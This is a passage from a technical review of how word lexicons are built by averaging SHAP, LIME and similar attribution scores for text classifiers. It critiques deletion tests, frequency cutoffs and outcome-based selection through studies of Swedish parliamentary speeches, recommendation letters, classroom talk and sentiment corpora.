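A correct lexicon can score poorly on a deletion test when words are redundant. In the model where one word of praise is enough, removing a single word from a review with three leaves the output at 1. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, calculated the size of this effect in two toy models, each with four inputs. In both models, one pair of inputs is worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the first model, either input is enough to earn its pair's value, and the best order of removal produces drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.6. The second model requires both inputs of a pair, and the best order produces drops of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.925. A perfect explanation of the first model would therefore score lower than a mediocre explanation of the second.

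Trained networks differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Correcting for these limits changed the ranking of models considerably but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. The 2019 comparison ranks the three formulas within each network, so it is probably sound. But comparing the heights of the sentiment and newsgroup curves does not reveal which network its lexicon describes better.

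A more basic difficulty is that texts with missing words look unlike anything in the training data. Removing "not", "the" and "was" from a sentence may change the prediction because the model relied on those words, or because what remains is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a BERT model trained to rate single words. Hiding the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The model's output for that token depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed used in training, yet every score measures a change from that output.

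Their remedy is to show the model incomplete texts during training. They doubled each training batch by adding copies of its texts with most of the tokens removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Deletion scores also changed sharply. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleting the words chosen by a random search lowered the model's confidence by 55.8 points after ordinary training and by 31.6 points after training with incomplete texts. The two versions are different models, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone, but it shows how strongly the test depends on how a model handles incomplete text.

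The method of removing words also matters. For a RoBERTa sentiment model, Hase and colleagues found that cutting words out, as both studies of word lists did, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and preventing the model from attending to them. They recommend blocking attention or using mask tokens for models without the special training.

ROAR, an earlier test, retrains the model on inputs without the highest-ranked features. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes it as a way to separate the features' importance from the shift in the data that removing them causes. ROAR cannot assess the explanation of a single text, but this is no drawback for a lexicon, which covers a whole collection. However, the retrained model is not the one the lexicon describes. If "superb" disappears from the training texts, the new model can learn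 to rely on "wonderful", and accuracy may hardly change even though the original model relied on "superb".

A precaution that takes less work is to compare the chosen words with random ones. *J-Miner* (2026) does this for classifiers built from a small Qwen language model by removing the same number of random words from the same text. This controls for how many words are missing but not for what kind, and losing two adjectives usually damages a sentence less than losing two verbs.

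Test designers can easily overlook how much text a test removes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in newer tests that keep or hide each word at random, using its attribution score as the probability of keeping it. An explanation method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone, so Huang and Chan rescale the scores to make every method keep the same expected share of words. The top-twenty test of 2023 has no such adjustment. A list with "the", "to" and "this" removes far more text than a list of rare words, and part of its higher score may come from that difference.

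## Political speeches and recommendation letters: which predictions and words are counted

Before applying any combining formula, researchers must decide which predictions and words to include in the table of attribution scores. Studies of political speeches, recommendation letters and classroom talk made different choices, some of which shaped the published word lists as much as the classifiers did.

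### Telling two Swedish parties apart

Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, trained a Swedish version of BERT to tell whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from the Social Democrats or the Moderates, the main parties of the left and right. The speeches date from 1993 to 2018. The researchers blanked out the party names and references to politicians that an automatic search could find, because a speaker who attacks the Moderates probably doesn't belong to that party. They also dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words, which are mostly procedural.

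The classifier was about 80% accurate on a validation set of 2,000 speeches. Two people who tried the task on 100 speeches scored 58% and 56%. Logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight, reached 77%, and adding two- and three-word phrases did not improve it. Single words evidently provide most of the predictive information, so this task should suit a lexicon better than most tasks do.

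The researchers built the lexicon with LIME, so the scores are not Shapley values. According to *Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications* (Saynova, 2023), LIME made 5,000 shortened versions of each speech, and whenever it removed a word it removed every occurrence, so each word has one score per speech.

The published procedure then keeps only the speeches that the classifier got right, which would be 1,599 of the 2,000. (The account of the results mentions all 2,000, so the filter may not have applied to the printed lists.) From each speech it takes the ten words with the largest scores. Words that pushed towards the Moderates go on one list and words that pushed towards the Social Democrats on another, and a word can be on both. Each word's final score is

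$$h_j=\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ij},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the LIME score of word $j$ in speech $i$, $N$ is the number of speeches, and $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in them.

This produced 2,043 words for the Moderates and 2,085 for the Social Democrats. Dropping words found in two or fewer speeches shortened the lists to 1,456 and 1,334 words, reductions of 29% and 36%.

The top five words for the Moderates were the Swedish words for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation", "benefits dependency", "of peace" and "able to work". For the Social Democrats they were "the deliberation", "moderate-led", "kd" (short for the Christian Democrats), "the tax cuts" and a term for the parties of the right. Words such as "as", "one", "have" and "of" ranked last. Saynova and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked words concern taxes and employment, the main subjects that divide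 left and right in Sweden. However, three of the top five Social Democrat words name political opponents, the kind of clue that the blanking was supposed to remove.

The researchers also tried a second ordering, based on word embeddings, which are vectors that place words used in similar contexts close together. They found the direction in which the listed words' vectors spread out most and sorted the words by their position along it. Specialised terms such as "expenditure area", "the budget bill" and "employment tax credit" were at one end of the Moderate list, and "beautiful" and "classic" were at the other. LIME's scores don't affect the order of the listed words, so the first word is a specialised one but not necessarily one the classifier relies on heavily.

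### Ten words per speech

Keeping only the ten words with the largest scores in each speech makes a long list manageable, but the formula still divides by all occurrences of a word, so a score outside the top ten counts as zero. A score's rank depends on the other words in the speech, so a score of 0.05 may rank third in one speech and thirtieth in another.

Counting only the top ten words in each speech can even reverse the direction of a word's average score. Suppose a word scores 0.10 in one speech and −0.04 in three others, and a word needs a score of at least 0.05 in either direction to make the top ten. The full average is (0.10 − 0.12)/4 = −0.005, slightly towards the negative class. With the limit, the three negative scores count as zero and the average becomes 0.10/4 = 0.025, towards the positive class.

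Dividing by $m_j$ also lowers the scores of common words, because LIME gives a word one score per speech while $m_j$ counts every occurrence. If a grammatical word occurs twenty times in each speech and removing all twenty changes the prediction by 0.05, its final score is 0.0025. A noun that has the same effect but occurs once per speech keeps its 0.05. "As" and "one" rank last partly because of this division, so their ranks are weak evidence that the classifier ignores function words.

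Another result in the same study suggests that the model does use general words. For each of the 2,000 speeches, the researchers added up the positions of its ten strongest words on a scale from general to specialised. The sum fell on the general side for 1,789 speeches, or 89%. The strongest words in most speeches were therefore mainly general ones, although a reader who saw only the top of the lists would guess that talk of taxes and benefits drives most predictions.

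The classifier was right about 88% of the 211 speeches on the specialised side and 79% of the rest. This nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (a rough 95% interval runs from 4 to 14 points). Saynova and colleagues treat it as an indication that explanations with content words are associated with correct predictions, but they note how few speeches are in the specialised group. The cause of the gap is unknown. Speeches about the budget may be easier to assign to a party, whichever words the classifier uses. Most of the classifier's correct predictions are also outside the specialised group, which accounts for only 186 of the 1,599.

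### Keeping only correct predictions

Dropping the errors can hide how a word contributes to wrong predictions, even when the list is meant only to show what the classifier has learned. In a hypothetical set of 100 speeches that mention tax cuts, 60 are by Moderates, and the term scores 0.3 towards the Moderates in each. The other 40 are by Social Democrats who attack the cuts. In 25 of these, the term again scores 0.3 and the classifier wrongly predicts "Moderate". In the remaining 15, it scores −0.1 and the prediction is right. The term's average is 0.24 over all 100 speeches and 0.22 over the 75 correct ones. The list therefore barely changes, although the second average leaves out all 25 speeches in which the term pushed the classifier towards the wrong party.

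*Explaining News Bias Detection* compared two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles, averaging SHAP scores separately for sentences flagged correctly, flagged wrongly and correctly left unflagged. In one classifier, words had larger scores on average in wrongly flagged sentences than in correctly flagged ones, while the other showed the reverse. A word list built only from correct predictions would have missed this difference, which matters to a newsroom because large scores in the first classifier don't indicate that a flag is justified.

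Even this study left out most of the classifiers' errors, because it did not examine the biased sentences they failed to flag. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 1,000 sentences in which the first classifier wrongly flagged 37 and missed 111, and the second wrongly flagged 12 and missed 165. The comparison of word scores therefore covers a quarter of the first classifier's errors and about 7% of the second's.

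An audit may reasonably concentrate on the mistakes instead. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used SHAP to investigate why five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon, flag harmless comments and miss hateful ones. But a list drawn only from mistakes leaves out the correct predictions. The name of a minority that scores high in wrongly flagged comments may score just as high in rightly flagged ones, and only a comparison of the two groups can show whether it distinguishes the errors.

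Grouping texts by the class that the model predicted distorts the averages more directly. The scores in a text add up to the model's output minus a baseline, so choosing texts with a high output tends to choose texts in which each word happened to score high. For example, a word might add 1 to the log-odds in half of all texts and subtract 1 in the other half, so its average is zero. The remaining words together contribute −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, equally often whatever the first word's score. The model predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

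Three of the four totals are positive when the word adds 1, but only one is when it subtracts 1. The texts predicted positive therefore contain three scores of 1 for every score of −1, so the word's average score in them is 0.5. In the texts predicted negative, it is −0.5. A researcher who makes one list per predicted class would find the word pushing towards "positive" in one list and "negative" in the other, and in both lists the word's effect would look more consistent than it is. This doesn't happen if a word has the same score everywhere, so the problem is worst for context-aware models.

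### Averaging over every letter

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, did not select by outcome. They studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology, 69% of them about men. The letters had placeholders for names, and the researchers changed "he", "Mr", "father" and similar words to female equivalents. They then trained three neural networks (DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2) to predict the applicant's gender from the edited letters.

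For DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the researchers averaged SHAP scores over all the letters, including those used for training. For Llama 2, the largest of the three models, they used a random sample of 100 letters to save computing time. They kept tokens that appeared at least 20 times, ranked them by signed mean SHAP score, and listed the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender. The words listed for women included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children", while those for men included "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble".

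Alexander and colleagues conclude that such letters contain cues to gender that are hard to remove. The classifiers' results support this only weakly. With names removed but pronouns intact, DistilBERT was right 99.9% of the time. Without the explicit cues, it was right 63% of the time and the other two classifiers 61%, which is less than the 69% a program would score by always answering "male". A fairer measure averages the share of women's letters and the share of men's letters classified correctly. On this measure, DistilBERT scores 57% and a coin toss 50%. The word lists therefore describe classifiers that mostly fail to tell the letters apart, and a word can rank high on the lists without being much use as a clue to gender.

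### Averages over thirteen kinds of classroom talk

*Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* also averaged SHAP values over every test utterance, separately for each class. One BERT model classified utterances into ten types of contribution and another into three moods. The words with the highest averages for "building shared understanding" included "compare", "therefore", "radius" and "diagram". Those for "using scripting" (following the instructions for working together) included "derive", "hypothesis" and "researcher". Several words came straight from the task sheet or the instructions, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model separated the two activities sensibly.

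For "regulating scripting", 18 of the top 20 words had negative scores, and the two positive ones were "02" and "ten". Yet the model identified this class about as well as it did "building shared understanding". The study concludes that good performance does not guarantee an explanation that makes sense to people.

The mood lists show how a word's scores for different classes depend on each other. The probabilities of the three classes always sum to 1, so a word that raises one must lower the others by the same total, and its three Shapley values sum to zero. The published scores for "hate", for example, are 0.30 for negative, −0.23 for neutral and −0.07 for positive. Scores for a positive mood were tiny throughout, so the neutral list had to be close to the negative list with the signs reversed, and it adds almost no information. "Huh" scored 0.78 for a negative mood and −0.77 for a neutral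 one, "wah" scored 0.76 and −0.75, and every word in the neutral top 20 had a negative score. The study suggests that the model may treat a neutral mood as the absence of the other two, but the fixed sum is a simpler explanation for the reversed signs.

Unlike grouping by prediction, averaging over all utterances yields a word list even for classes that the model never predicts. The model never predicted two of the ten types of contribution, but the averages still showed which words raised their scores.

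The filter used for the recommendation letters would have deleted the three strongest words for a negative mood, "huh", "wah" and "uh", because none of them is a noun, verb or adjective. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) similarly warn in *Fightin’ Words*, a study of word lists from US Senate speeches, that a list of words to ignore would remove "her" from speeches about abortion, where the word almost certainly has political content.

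### How many occurrences are enough

Cutoffs of three speeches or 20 occurrences are meant to keep out words whose averages are accidents. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the word occurs $n$ times, the standard error of its signed mean is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the average in the sample and the average over many more texts of the same kind. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.17 for three occurrences and 0.07 for 20. Raising the cutoff from three to 20 therefore reduces chance errors but doesn't remove them. Among 1,000 words that have no effect on average and occur 20 times each, the ten most extreme means would be more than about 0.17 from zero, compared with 0.45 for words that occur three times, if the means are normally distributed. Words just above the cutoff are still the most likely to reach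 the top of the list by chance.

Monroe and colleagues describe the same problem in lists of words that distinguish two groups of speakers. They say a frequency cutoff generally removes the worst cases but doesn't solve the problem. Their example is a well-known ranking of baby names by parents' education, which included only names that occurred at least ten times. They suspect the top names occurred barely more than ten times.

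One remedy is to divide each estimate by its standard error. For Senate speeches on abortion, words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" ranked near the top without this step. After the division, the top Democratic words were about women and their right to choose, and the top Republican words were about babies and the medical procedure. These scores measured how often each party used a word, so they were not attribution scores, but the step works for any average. A word with a mean of 0.40 from three occurrences gets 0.40/0.17 = 2.3, while a word with a mean of 0.25 from 20 occurrences gets 0.25/0.07 = 3.7 and moves ahead.

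Dividing by the standard error favours common words, because even a tiny effect becomes statistically certain after enough occurrences. Monroe and colleagues found "the" and "of" too high in their ranking. They therefore recommend shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards zero and pulls hardest where there is little data. A simple version for attribution scores adds ten imaginary occurrences that score zero. The mean of 0.40 from three occurrences then falls to 0.09, and the mean of 0.25 from 20 falls only to 0.17. A word with a mean of 0.01 from 10,000 occurrences stays at 0.01, so it ranks below both.

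All this applies to the signed mean. A valid margin of error is harder to get for the mean absolute score. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that researchers and software widely use this score, but that no method existed for constructing confidence intervals for it. The paper aims to provide one.

A cutoff of 20 occurrences can fail to serve its purpose when only some of the letters are sampled, as with the 100 used for Llama 2. A word that occurs 20 times in all 8,992 letters will occur about 0.2 times, on average, in a random 100. If the cutoff applied to the whole collection, a word could qualify and then be averaged from a single occurrence. If it applied to the sample, a word needed roughly 1,800 occurrences in the collection to be expected to qualify, which would have excluded most of the words that passed for the other two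 models. Either way, differences between the Llama list and the others may come from the sampling.

*$\phi$-Table* (2025) ranked features in tables of data by SHAP scores from 50, 100 and 300 cases and compared the results with a ranking from up to 600. The rankings were already stable with small samples. This doesn't show that a sample of 100 letters is large enough to score words, because most words occur in it a few times or never, whereas 50 rows of a table supply 50 scores for every feature.

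The classroom study reports no minimum number of times a word must occur to be counted. Its test set had about 900 utterances for the ten types of contribution and 805 different words, so many of those words probably occurred only once or twice.

Counting occurrences can also overstate the evidence. If a word occurs 20 times but in only four letters, and has the same score throughout each letter, the standard error is 0.3/√4 = 0.15, about the same as for four separate occurrences. Saynova and colleagues avoided this by counting speeches instead. That does not help if one member of parliament gave all three speeches, and they warn that frequent speakers may cause some of the patterns in ordinary words.

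### Going back to the texts

A reader can learn a lot about a listed word by seeing it in context. The procedure for the Swedish speeches ends by printing each top word with the words around it, 20 on each side in the published example. For the Social Democrats' "labour market policy", the researchers print two passages in which speakers call for more training and more support for people seeking work, and they conclude that the term fits the party.

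The passages show how politicians used the term, not how the classifier used it. "The budget bill" appeared on both parties' lists, and the researchers suppose that the parties mention it in different contexts. Printing the LIME score beside each passage, for speeches from both parties, would test this explanation. If the score changed sign with the argument being made, the classifier would be responding to context.

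In the classroom study, "alcohol" raised the scores of three types of contribution to problem solving, although the task was about geometry. The transcripts showed that the task concerned the width of a road and that the students had started talking about drink-driving. The study calls the word spurious, but "radius" and "wheelbase" seem to work in much the same way. They look more plausible on a list, but they too belong to this one task, and a class discussing a different problem would hardly use them.

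Alexander and colleagues also hid one word at a time from DistilBERT and counted how often its answer changed. Hiding "liked" changed six answers from female to male and almost none the other way, so the word had pushed the model toward answering female. The counts are small and come only from letters that DistilBERT classified correctly at first but misclassified after the researchers masked the suspected cues and retrained it. The masked words were especially likely to matter in those letters.

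The same test shows why counting words in the letters cannot replace an explanation of the model. The researchers also ranked words without a classifier, using TF-IDF, a measure of how typical a word is of one set of texts. By this measure, "support", "research" and "leadership" were more typical of letters about women. Yet hiding these words changed DistilBERT's answer from male to female more often than from female to male, so in those letters the model had used them as signs of a man. "Rotation" showed the reverse pattern. The two methods gave opposite directions for four of the ten words tested.

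Finally, the researchers masked the top words from the SHAP lists in all the letters and retrained the three models. They measured macro F1, which weights both genders equally. A coin toss would score about 0.48. DistilBERT fell from 0.577 to 0.550, RoBERTa from 0.553 to 0.550, and Llama 2 from 0.561 to 0.408. The researchers took these drops as evidence that the models had relied heavily on the masked words, but RoBERTa's drop was negligible and DistilBERT kept most of its small lead over a coin toss.

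Llama 2's macro F1 dropped sharply because the retrained model had stopped distinguishing the letters at all. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 69% and its macro F1 was 0.408, exactly the scores a program gets by answering "male" every time. Masking may have removed the clues the model needed, or the training may have failed because Llama 2 has no mask token and the researchers had to fill the gaps with its token for unknown words. Retraining on letters with the same number of random words masked would help tell these explanations apart.

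## Sentiment and emotion lexicons: what is lost when context is dropped

A context-aware model can treat "fabulous" as praise in one review and as part of a complaint in another. A lexicon gives the word a single score, so it loses some of what the model learned. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured this loss in *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*. They built lexicons from simple models that ignore word order and from context-aware models, then tested each lexicon as a classifier and asked people to judge its words.

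The researchers wanted lists that social scientists could use to study how people express moods and traits. They distinguish lists that "explain the model" from lists that "explain the world". For the sentence "The food was pretty and tasty!", they suggest, Shapley values might single out "food" and the exclamation mark, while a list written by people would pick "pretty" and "tasty". The Shapley values could be right about what the model relies on even if people are right about which words express sentiment in English.

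### The corpora and the models

The lexicons come from eight collections of English texts. Three consist of reviews labelled positive or negative (Yelp, Amazon food and Amazon toys), with 17,666 to 27,592 training texts each. The other five come from the NRC emotion data and contain texts of about 19 words. Each covers one emotion (joy, fear, anger, sadness or surprise), and the model decides whether a text expresses it. The researchers used further collections only for testing, including song lyrics, everyday dialogues and sentences from film reviews. According to Geng and colleagues' code repository, all the lexicons were built from training texts.

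Two of the models ignore word order: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a linear boundary, and a small feed-forward network. Both receive a text as the average of its words' FastText vectors, lists of numbers learned beforehand from a large body of web text. To score a word, the researchers fed its vector alone into the trained model and recorded the output. These two lexicons therefore involve no local explanations and no averaging over texts. In a still simpler baseline, each word's score was the correlation between its count in a text and the text's label.

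The context-aware models were an LSTM, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The LSTM's lexicon uses attention weights, which the network computes to set how much each word counts. A word's score is its average weight in positive texts minus its average weight in negative ones. For DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the researchers built one lexicon by masking, which records how the output changes when a mask token replaces the word, and another with Partition SHAP. The paper gives no formula for combining a word's SHAP scores, but every lexicon has one signed score per word.

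### Using the lexicon as a classifier

To classify a text $x$ with a lexicon, Geng and colleagues average the scores $s(w_i)$ of the $n$ words in the text that the lexicon contains. A logistic regression then converts the average into a probability:

$$\bar s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(w_i),\qquad P(\text{positive}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\bar s(x))}}.$$

The researchers fit the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a small calibration set from the same collection as the test texts, with no overlap between the two. Suppose favourable Yelp reviews average above 0.5 on a lexicon and unfavourable ones below 0.1, while joyful songs average 0.2 and other songs 0.05. A cutoff of 0.3 would work for the reviews but reject nearly every joyful song. Calibration moves the cutoff without changing any word's score, so the test measures how well the lexicon ranks texts. The researchers calibrated the original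 models' outputs in the same way, so the comparison is fair.

The table gives mean F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive texts that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. "Same corpus" means the test texts come from the collection that supplied the lexicon, and "other corpora" means they come from elsewhere. Some of these transfers are hard, such as using a lexicon from restaurant reviews to recognise joyful song lyrics.

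| Model and source of word scores | Model, same corpus | Lexicon, same corpus | Model, other corpora | Lexicon, other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with labels | – | 0.714 | – | 0.598 |
| SVM, single words | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.684 |
| Feed-forward network, single words | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
| LSTM, attention | 0.899 | 0.756 | 0.654 | 0.609 |
| DistilBERT, masking | 0.825 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.650 |
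| DistilBERT, Partition SHAP | 0.825 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.641 |
| RoBERTa, masking | 0.851 | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.617 |
| RoBERTa, Partition SHAP | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.649 |

RoBERTa beats the SVM by 0.060 on the same corpus and by 0.081 on other corpora, but its SHAP lexicon trails the SVM's lexicon by 0.005 on the same corpus and by 0.035 on the others. The same-corpus gap between the lexicons could easily be chance (p = 0.55), but the gap on other corpora probably isn't (p = 0.002).

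Geng and colleagues conclude that simple models produce lexicons that generalise better, but their results firmly support only the weaker conclusion that a better model did not produce a better lexicon. The evidence for the stronger conclusion comes mostly from the SVM. The feed-forward network's lexicon performs slightly worse than RoBERTa's SHAP lexicon on the same corpus and slightly better on other corpora, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

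### Where RoBERTa's advantage goes

The SVM's lexicon loses almost nothing because the SVM already works like a lexicon. Write $v_i$ for the vector of word $i$, and $u$ and $b_0$ for the weights and the constant that the SVM learned. Its output for a text is

$$f(x)=u\cdot\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i v_i\Bigr)+b_0=\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(u\cdot v_i+b_0\bigr)=\frac1n\sum_i s(w_i).$$

For a linear model, the average of the word scores is exactly the model's output if the lexicon contains every word in the text. A lexicon built from restaurant reviews will lack some words that occur in songs, but the drop from 0.687 to 0.684 suggests that missing words have little effect. The feed-forward network is not linear, so this equality doesn't hold for it, but replacing it with its lexicon also reduced performance only slightly.

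For RoBERTa, let $\phi_i$ be the Shapley value of word $i$ in a particular text and $m(w_i)$ the word's signed mean over the explanation set. Local accuracy then gives

$$f(x)-f(\varnothing)=\sum_i m(w_i)+\sum_i\bigl[\phi_i-m(w_i)\bigr].$$

A lexicon of signed means keeps the first sum and discards the second, which contains every adjustment the model made for the surrounding words. An SVM that averages word vectors cannot make such adjustments, so RoBERTa's advantage probably comes largely from them. Geng and colleagues give the example of "anything but fabulous", in which a lexicon still marks "fabulous" as positive. No choice of single-word scores can fix this in general, as the "not good" example showed.

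Losing context explains only part of RoBERTa's total drop of 0.119. The SVM's lexicon shows that a list with one score per word can reach at least 0.684 on other corpora, but RoBERTa's SHAP lexicon reaches only 0.649. At least 0.035 of the drop, or nearly a third, must therefore come from the particular scores on the list. Training chose the SVM's weights so that their average separates the two classes, whereas SHAP scores divide up individual predictions and are not adjusted to work as an average. Averaging over the words of a text may also put SHAP scores at a disadvantage, because Shapley values add up to the model's output, and two reviews with the same total but different lengths get different averages.

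One possible remedy is to score pairs of words as well as single words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks* uses Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint contribution of two words to the output.

In a few sample sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that attention weights tracked Shapley values only weakly and inconsistently, so they are not a good substitute, even though they take less compute. A lexicon of word pairs could give "not good" its own entry, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and most would occur too rarely for a stable average.

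### What people thought of the words

For the human ratings, Geng and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring words from each lexicon and, for sentiment, also the 100 lowest-scoring words. They did this separately for words that occurred once in the training corpus and words that occurred at least five times. Five paid raters decided whether each word describes the sentiment or emotion, is related to it, or is unrelated. A word counted as reasonable if at least 80% of valid responses chose "describes" or "related". This standard is generous, since the instructions gave "cake" as an example of a word related to positive sentiment.

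The table shows the percentage of reasonable words.

| Lexicon | Sentiment, seen once | Sentiment, frequent | Emotion, seen once | Emotion, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with labels | 7.0 | 32.9 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| SVM | 31.2 | 59.5 | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Feed-forward network | 37.2 | 63.7 | 16.6 | 22.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 11.5 | 59.7 | 11.4 | 21.0 |
| DistilBERT, masking | 17.5 | 56.2 | 14.2 | 22.4 |
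| DistilBERT, Partition SHAP | 11.2 | 35.4 | 7.8 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa, masking | 12.2 | 35.4 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa, Partition SHAP | 15.2 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

Raters judged 63.7% of the frequent sentiment words reasonable for the feed-forward network and 35.8% for RoBERTa with SHAP. Geng and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difference between simple and context-aware models, but other results in the table don't fit this explanation. The LSTM is context-aware, yet its list did as well as the SVM's. DistilBERT's list scored 56.2% with masking and 35.4% with SHAP, so changing only the explanation method shifted the score by 21 points. For frequent emotion words, RoBERTa with SHAP scored about the same as the simple models.

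Partition SHAP may be partly responsible for the odd words. When Geng and colleagues highlighted the top-scoring words in sample sentences, SHAP often marked neutral words that were next to emotional ones. Partition SHAP shares credit among neighbouring words, so "waiter" can pick up a negative score from "rude" beside it. If this happens in many reviews, averaging will not remove the error.

Ignoring context doesn't guarantee a sensible list either, as the poor ratings for the correlation baseline show. The SVM and the feed-forward network also benefit from FastText vectors, which are similar for words used in similar ways. The most negative word on the network's Yelp list is the misspelling "discusting", probably because its vector is close to that of "disgusting", so the network needs few or no examples of the misspelling. The vectors help most with words seen once, where the network's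 list scored 37.2% and RoBERTa's SHAP list, which has only one local explanation for each such word, scored 15.2%. DistilBERT's masking list for Yelp has "overcharging" and "gimmick" among its 50 most positive words and "tastiest" among its 50 most negative. These placements may be due to chance features of a few sentences.

The correlations between lexicons also depend on these choices. Geng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 for the simple models, averaged over the corpora, but this covers only one pair, the SVM and the feed-forward network. Both use the same word vectors, so their close agreement is unsurprising. The correlation baseline ignores context as they do, yet its correlations with them are only 0.27 and 0.30.

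Correlations between lexicons from context-aware models range from 0.11 to 0.63. The highest is between the SHAP lexicons of DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The masking and SHAP lexicons of the same model correlate at 0.33 for RoBERTa and 0.22 for DistilBERT. Changing the explanation method therefore altered the list more than switching between these two models while keeping SHAP. These comparisons don't include retrained copies of one model, which can also disagree.

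### An odd list may be faithful

When raters reject a word on RoBERTa's list, the list may misrepresent the model, or the model may really rely on a word that people consider irrelevant. Neither of Geng and colleagues' tests can distinguish these cases, because the raters judged words without reference to any model and the classifier test compared the lexicon's predictions with the correct labels. Comparing those predictions with RoBERTa's own, including its mistakes, would have tested faithfulness better, and a deletion test on RoBERTa would also have helped.

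An earlier study suggests that context-aware models do use words that people overlook. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, asked 622 people to judge the style of 500 texts and highlight the words that indicated it. They compared these highlights with scores from a variant of Integrated Gradients for BERT classifiers. The match was closest for joy, but even there the correlation was only 0.288. "Movies", "documentary" and "baseball" scored high for joy, although people did not highlight them. The correlation could differ for Shapley values, but any accurate explanation should reveal a model's reliance on topic words, because that reliance is a property of the model.

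People are also an uncertain standard, since the annotators agreed on a text's style 73.2% of the time, but their agreement on individual words was only 27.7%. Hayati and colleagues therefore say that BERT and people differ, without calling BERT wrong. They also used each word list as a simple classifier, which assigned a style to a text if it contained at least one of the list's top words. The human list did better for most styles, but BERT's did better for impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear. For fear, content words such as "facebook" and "theatre" helped because they also occurred in the test data, but they would be unreliable clues in texts from another source.

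*StyLEx* (2022) tested whether models improve when they learn from the words that people highlight.

On politeness texts from a new source, *StyLEx* reached an F1 of 74.18%, compared with 71.48% for an ordinary BERT model. The paper links this gain, the largest for any style, to the many spurious content words in the original politeness data. If that is correct, a word list built from the ordinary model should contain such words, and raters would mark the list down for them even though it describes the model accurately.

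The number 7 is a similar case. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, built word lists for an LSTM that classifies film reviews. They used Integrated Gradients and three related methods instead of SHAP, which they had found far slower. A word's final score was the number of times it was among a review's five highest-scoring words, minus the number of times it was among the five lowest, divided by its number of occurrences. "7" received the maximum of 1.0, above "enjoyable" and "excellent", so it was among the top five in every review that contained it. AFINN, a sentiment lexicon written by people, gives it no positive value. Reviewers presumably wrote ratings such as 7/10, so the number helps the model classify reviews even though it expresses no feeling in ordinary English.

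Agreement with people and faithfulness need not conflict, though. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also measured how well the model performs when given only the highest-ranked words, and when given only the rest. Integrated Gradients did best on this measure, at 0.92 against 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. Its word scores also agreed best with AFINN, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.58 to 0.61. This evidence is limited because it covers four methods on one model, and two of the methods are equivalent. The correlations also exclude words with final scores below 0.25 in absolute value.

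The same study's image experiments show that an explanation can look right and still leave out information needed for the correct classification. In a photograph of a building at sunset, 91% of the pixels an explanation method ranked highest fell inside the box people had drawn around the building. Those pixels showed mostly orange sky, and the model's confidence in the correct answer was only 0.04 when it was given nothing else. In a photograph of a parachutist, none of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the box, but the blue sky they showed was enough for a confidence of 0.96.

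A sensible word list can mislead in the same way. The feed-forward network's list may be a good guide to how reviewers praise and complain, partly because the network's word vectors come from web text, but it doesn't show whether RoBERTa uses those words. Someone could reasonably prefer it to RoBERTa's SHAP list for studying the language of reviews, but not for auditing RoBERTa.

### Other tasks and languages

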